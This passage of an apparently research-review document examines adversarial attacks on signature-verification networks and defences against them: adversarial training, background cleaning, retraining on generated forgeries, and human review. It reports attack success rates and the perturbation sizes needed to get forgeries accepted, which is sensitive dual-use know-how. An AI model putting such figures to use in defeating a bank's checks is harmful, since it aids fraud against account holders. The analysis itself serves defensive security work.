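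This result shows that the generators left detectable traces in the movement, but those traces may not be visible in the finished writing. If a program drew a perfect copy of a signature at a constant speed, a detector could use the recording to find that the pen never slowed at a sharp turn, but a person looking at the line would see nothing wrong. The effect of showing people the movement is uncertain. An earlier crowdsourcing paper, also titled *Signature recognition* (2016), tested laypeople with images, videos and time sequences of real signatures. Human performance ranged from 7% to 80% depending on the scenario, but the abstract doesn't specify what these percentages measure.

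### How many forgeries could pass both checks?

Neither the four attack studies without outside judges nor the experiments on human performance tested the same adversarial signatures on both a verifier and people. The share that would pass both checks is therefore unknown, but the separate results allow some cautious estimates.

If a perturbation is invisible, people should accept the altered forgery about as often as the unaltered one. Suppose an attack gets 100 skilled forgeries past a verifier, and the forgeries are as good as those in Morocho's experiment. One untrained reviewer would then accept about 38. If the noise is visible, the reviewer should accept fewer, unless they mistake it for a scanning flaw.

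Even 38 may be too high, because attacks usually start with forgeries that the verifier has already rejected, and these may be cruder than average. But a reviewer who knows that the machine accepted a signature may look less carefully. Noise could also hide a hesitant line and lead an examiner to give an inconclusive answer instead of identifying the forgery.

Random forgeries should succeed much less often against people who can compare them with a reference signature, because faint noise leaves the other person's strokes in place. The attacks that fool networks nearly 100% of the time are therefore most dangerous where nobody compares the signatures.

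Machines' errors may overlap more with people's when the forgeries are ordinary. The similarities that caused SigDiffuser's errors, such as stroke slant, could also mislead a person. Hicklin and colleagues used a program to help select writers with similar handwriting, and examiners then confused some of them, which also hints at an overlap. But the study doesn't report separate error rates for the pairs the program suggested.

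The 2006 La Trobe trial gave people and machines the same signatures, but the published totals don't show how many forgeries would get past both a machine and an examiner. The counts imply 90 forgeries. One verifier accepted 20% of them, or 18. The average examiner accepted about 4, identified 37 as forged and was undecided on 49. If a bank pays only when the examiner also calls a signature genuine, between 0 and about 4 forgeries would pass both checks. If it pays unless the examiner calls the signature forged, between 0 and 18 would pass. Narrowing these ranges would require a record of which forgeries each examiner and each machine accepted.

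An experiment on adversarial signatures would need the same kind of record, as well as genuine signatures with similar noise. If people rejected the noisy genuine signatures as often as the altered forgeries, they would be reacting to the noise, and an attacker could improve the forgery by making the noise fainter. If they rejected only the forgeries, they would be reacting to the handwriting, and fainter noise would not help.

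## Which defences work, and against whom?

No published defence reliably stops an attacker who knows both the verifier and the defence, but some work well against attackers who know less. In 2019 experiments by Hafemann and colleagues, cleaning the background cut the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate with random forgeries from about 99% to 0%, but the attack was not designed to withstand the cleaning. Verifiers retrained on computer-generated signatures have accepted fewer than 1% of such signatures, but this result may not hold for better generators.

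### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training shows a network altered images while it is still learning. Hafemann and colleagues had the most success with a version known as the Madry defence, which treats training as a minimax problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(X + δ, y; θ) ], with ‖δ‖₂ < ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights, X for a training image, y for its writer, δ for a change to the image, J for the loss, and E for an average over the training images. The inner part searches for the change within the limit ε that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The two steps alternate throughout training, so each weight update uses attacks on the current weights.

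Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.1 on an ordinary image and 3 on the worst altered version, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training prefers the first set and minimax training the second. Robustness can therefore cost accuracy, and the researchers kept ε at 2 because higher limits made the network worse at naming writers. If brightness ran from 0 to 1 during training, which seems likely, a limit of 2 is equivalent to an RMSE of

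255 × 2 / √33,000 ≈ 2.8

An attacker with full knowledge of the hardened network still succeeded almost every time. The Carlini-Wagner attack got 98% of random forgeries and all the skilled ones accepted, but it needed more noise because the training had made small changes less effective. The noise's average RMSE rose from about 6 to about 11 for random forgeries and from about 3 to between 6 and 7 for skilled ones. For attacks meant to get genuine signatures rejected, it rose from about 1.4 to between 3.2 and 3.5, slightly more than the limit used in training.

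The defence helped more when the attacker lacked the network and wanted genuine signatures rejected, cutting the one-step attack's success rate from 60–64% to 22–23%. With skilled forgeries, however, the one-step attack succeeded more often against the hardened network. Its success rate rose from 34–41% to 46–49% when the attacker had full knowledge, and from about 2% to 6–8% when the attacker lacked the network. This may be because adversarial training makes a network's slopes change more gradually, so a single long step is more likely to end up where the attacker intended.

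Guo and colleagues tried a simpler kind of adversarial training on Dey's SigNet. They trained it on a seven-to-three mix of normal data and images that their attack had already produced. The attack's success rate then fell from 99.71% to 93.70% on CEDAR and from 82.93% to 51.80% on the Bengali signatures.

Training on precomputed adversarial images teaches a network to resist attacks on its old weights, but a white-box attacker can compute a new attack on the new weights. Guo and colleagues don't report how many genuine signatures the retrained network rejected, so some of the fall in attack success on the Bengali set could have come from the network rejecting more signatures overall. Each attack also stopped after 50 steps, and a longer one might have succeeded more often.

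### Does more noise help a human checker?

Forcing an attacker to add more noise helps only if someone looks at the image, because a reviewer would have a better chance of noticing the noise. The printed example in which Hafemann and colleagues could see the noise has an RMSE of 10.34, slightly below the average needed to make the hardened network accept a random forgery.

The extra noise matters least for random forgeries, though, because a reviewer with a reference signature can already see that the handwriting is wrong. It matters more for skilled forgeries, whose handwriting may be convincing, but even with the defence these need only about as much noise as random forgeries needed without it. Nobody has tested whether adversarial training makes people catch more forgeries.

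### Cleaning the background

Background cleaning needs a brightness threshold that separates ink from paper. Otsu's method tries every threshold and picks the one with the highest value of

w₀ · w₁ · (μ₀ − μ₁)²

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of pixels on each side of the threshold and μ₀ and μ₁ are their average brightnesses.

Suppose 95% of an image is paper with a brightness of 250, and the rest is ink, half with a brightness of 40 and half with a brightness of 60. A threshold of 150 separates ink from paper and gives a score of 0.05 × 0.95 × 200² = 1,900. A threshold of 50 splits the ink into two groups and gives about 1,030, so the method selects 150. The program then blanks everything lighter than 150 and keeps the ink's shades of grey. This removes noise that darkens the paper from 250 to 235, but changes to the strokes and specks dark enough to count as ink remain.

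Hafemann and colleagues cleaned the images from their full-knowledge attacks and ran them through the verifiers again. The table gives the Carlini-Wagner results for the linear classifier. "Ensemble" is another form of adversarial training, which uses one-step attacks on the network itself and on two networks trained earlier.

| Training | Random forgeries: RMSE | Accepted before → after cleaning | Skilled forgeries: RMSE | Accepted before → after cleaning |
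|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.0 | 98.9% → 0% | 3.0 | 100% → 12.1% |
| Ensemble | 8.6 | 93.1% → 7.5% | 4.7 | 100% → 21.8% |
| Minimax | 10.8 | 98.3% → 45.4% | 6.2 | 100% → 77.0% |

The curved classifier shows the same pattern, still accepting 63% of random forgeries and 84% of skilled ones after minimax training. Cleaning also protected the linear verifier that used hand-designed texture features (CLBP), reducing the share of forgeries that the two gradient-free attacks got past it from 37% to 46% down to less than 2%.

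### Why the two defences can conflict

Adversarial training makes small changes ineffective, so the attack has to make large ones. Large changes are more likely to survive cleaning because they can make paper dark enough to count as ink. In the table, the more noise an attack needed for a given kind of forgery, the more often the forgery survived. The location of the changes may matter too. If adversarial training makes a network rely more on the strokes, the attack will put more of its changes there, where cleaning leaves them in place.

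If each verifier accepted 7 in 100 skilled forgeries without an attack, the ordinary network would accept about 18 in 100 after the attack and the cleaning, and the minimax network would accept about 79.

Despite this conflict, cleaning still helps a hardened network. It reduced the attack's success with random forgeries by more than half with the linear classifier and by more than a third with the curved one. The conflict also varies with the kind of adversarial training. Among Carlini-Wagner attacks meant to get genuine signatures rejected, only 2% to 3% still worked after cleaning on the ensemble-trained network, compared with 18% to 22% on the ordinary network and 76% to 77% on the minimax one. Ensemble training had hardly raised the noise needed for false rejections, so the attacker's changes remained small enough to remove.

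### What if the attacker expects the defence?

All these results come from an attack that ignored the cleaning. An attacker who knows about the cleaning can account for it and consider only changes that would survive, so Hafemann and colleagues warn that it is not a robust defence. Cleaning does make the search for such changes harder, because a pixel near the threshold switches abruptly between blank and ink, and gradients don't predict such jumps well. The researchers didn't measure how much harder. The ordinary network's 0% therefore doesn't show that it would be safer than the hardened one against an informed attacker.

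The attack by Li and colleagues already avoids much of the problem by changing only the ink, and *DR-SigAttack* is also designed to withstand defences.

Defences against altered images generally have a poor record. Hafemann and colleagues cite work in which Athalye and others bypassed almost all the defences presented at two leading conferences. The exception was minimax training, which protects only against changes within the limit chosen in training.

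Random changes to the input are harder for an attacker to plan for than a fixed cleaning step. Zhao and colleagues applied random transformations to pairs of ballot marks before MarkMatch compared them. Under attack, the verifier's accuracy rose from 36.3% to 48.0%, while its accuracy on unaltered marks fell from 95.4% to 93.9%. The defended accuracy under attack was still slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing on a balanced set of pairs. The attack's generator had apparently not been trained with the transformations, and an attacker who included them in training might reduce accuracy further.

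Other defences try to mislead attackers who learn by querying a system. Some slightly distort the scores a network returns without changing its decisions. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on computer vision in general, found that a leading defence of this kind fails when the attacker adapts to it.

Limiting the number of attempts is a simpler defence. The query attack that Zhao and colleagues tested on MarkMatch used 428 queries per pair in its search, far more than a bank would allow one customer.

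### Retraining on machine-made forgeries

A verifier's developers can also collect generated or robot-written signatures, label them as forgeries and continue training the verifier on them. Bird did this with 25 new signatures from each plotter and from a GAN, for one pass through the data. The network then accepted 2 of 25 iDraw copies instead of 8, 3 of 25 Line-us copies instead of 6, and 50 of 1,000 GAN images instead of 297.

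The plotter samples are too small for precise conclusions. The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 25% for the iDraw and from 4% to 30% for the Line-us. If retraining had flipped three verdicts at random, all three would have changed to rejections one time in eight, so the Line-us result could easily be due to chance. The fall for GAN images is much too large to be due to chance.

Bird doesn't report how the retrained network did on human signatures, so it may have learned to recognize the machines or just to reject more signatures of every kind. The training and test copies also came from the same two plotters, so the network could have learned details of their pens or movements that another robot would not share.

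Ngo and colleagues found in *Deep Generative Attacks and Countermeasures* that retraining verifiers on generated images brought acceptance of generated images below 1%, with little change in false rejections of genuine signatures. The tests included verifiers retrained on images from one generator and tested on images from the other. Retraining on random dots was less effective, and the verifiers still accepted 7% to 20% of GAN images, compared with 21% to 39% before. A classifier that learns to reject dots doesn't learn where to draw the boundary for images that look more like handwriting.

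How well retraining can work depends on how closely the generator imitates genuine signatures. If r is the verifier's false rejection rate, the share of generated signatures it accepts is at least

1 − r − d

where d measures how different the generated signatures are from the customer's genuine ones as a group. (This is the total variation distance. It is 0 if the generator produces every possible signature exactly as often as the customer does, and 1 if the two never produce the same image.) With a false rejection rate of 5% and d = 0.3, the verifier must accept at least 65% of the generated signatures, however it is trained. With a perfect generator, it must accept 95%.

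An acceptance rate below 1% without many more false rejections means the generated signatures differed greatly from genuine ones, so retraining succeeded in this study partly because the generators were weak.

A harder test would use generators that reproduce a person's natural variation. Giazitzis, Diaz and colleagues (2024) attacked SigmML, a writer-independent verifier, with a signature duplicator, which turns one signature into several slightly different versions. A quality check kept the variation in line with what was known of each writer. The attacks degraded SigmML's performance more than twice as much as skilled forgeries did.

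Labelling such duplicates as forgeries could teach a verifier to reject the customer's own variation. The retraining studies didn't include duplicators or test BISGAN, the generator Amjad and colleagues used to get 88.75% to 100% of images accepted. An attacker who knows about the retraining could train a new generator against the updated verifier, and the developers would then have to retrain it again.

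### Detectors, pen movements and protected scans

A bank could run a separate detector for machine-made images instead of retraining the verifier. Hao and Zheng (2025), in *Research on Detecting AI-Generated Forged Handwritten Signatures via Data-Efficient Image Transformers*, use a transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and weighs the relations between them. Such a detector can't replace a verifier, because a person's handwritten forgery isn't machine-made. Using both can also stop more genuine signatures, up to 7% if the verifier rejects 5% and the detector flags 2%. The detector should run on the original scan, because cleaning removes faint noise that could reveal tampering.

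*SignForensics* (Guarnera and Battiato, 2025) combines noise removal with several stages of authentication and reports accuracies of 100% on CEDAR, 94.79% on the Hindi signatures and 96.52% on the Bengali ones. However, these results are for ordinary signatures, and Dey's SigNet also scored 100% on CEDAR before attacks reduced its accuracy.

Recording the pen's movement gives a forger more to imitate. The verifier in *Online Handwritten Signature Verification Based on Temporal-Spatial Graph Attention Transformer* (2025) uses the pen's position, speed and pressure. A copied image contains none of these directly, but an attacker who can submit a digital recording can also alter the movement data. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* describes a defence, proposed by Yamashita and colleagues for networks that read handwriting, that transforms the recording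 as a time series. It is unknown whether this defence would protect a signature verifier.

Hafemann and colleagues suggest that even a verifier of scanned signatures could use the fact that a signature is the path of a pen. For example, it could estimate the path, redraw the signature from it and discard any marks that don't belong to a plausible stroke. That would remove scattered specks even if they were as dark as ink, but it would do little against a plotter, because a plotter's marks are strokes.

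None of this stops someone from copying a genuine signature from one document and pasting it into another. For scanned signatures, *AuthSig* uses a diffusion model to redraw the signature, keeping its letters and strokes recognizable, and adds a watermark meant to expose unauthorized reuse. This protects a customer only if they have never released an unmarked signature, which is unlikely for anyone who has signed letters or contracts.

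### Sending doubtful cases to people

A bank can send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. Suppose it pays automatically when the verifier's score is above 0.8, rejects anything below 0.4 and has a person review the rest. An attack that stops just past an ordinary threshold of 0.6 would then go to the reviewer. To avoid review, the attacker has to push the score above 0.8, which usually takes more noise. An attacker with full knowledge of the network could probably still do this, so the bank would also need to review a random sample of high-scoring signatures.

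Reviewers' errors limit the benefit of referring cheques to them. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 cheques, 10 of them forged, and refers 2,000 to reviewers, including all 10 forgeries. With the error rates of the individual online workers in Morocho's experiment, the reviewers would accept about 4 forgeries and reject about 640 genuine cheques. Pooling several reviewers' ratings would reduce this to about 2 forgeries accepted and 140 genuine cheques rejected, but each cheque would take more work.

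Forensic examiners make fewer errors, and so far they seem able to detect generated signatures. *Generative adversarial network for falsification of handwritten signatures* (2025) found that traditional examination was enough to reject a GAN's forgeries, mostly because of their poor visual quality, which future generators could improve. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence-generated handwriting/signatures* (2025), from the US forensic science standards body OSAC, lists the effect of such signatures on examiners' work as a research need.

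As well as using the score, a verifier could refer a signature for review if cleaning the background changes the verdict. In the 2019 experiments, this check would have caught every random forgery that Carlini-Wagner got past the ordinary network, because the network accepted none of them after cleaning. With the minimax-trained network, it would have missed about half of the random forgeries that got past the linear classifier and nearly two thirds of those that got past the curved one. Genuine signatures on stained or patterned paper might also trigger a review, so a bank would have to measure how often that happens.
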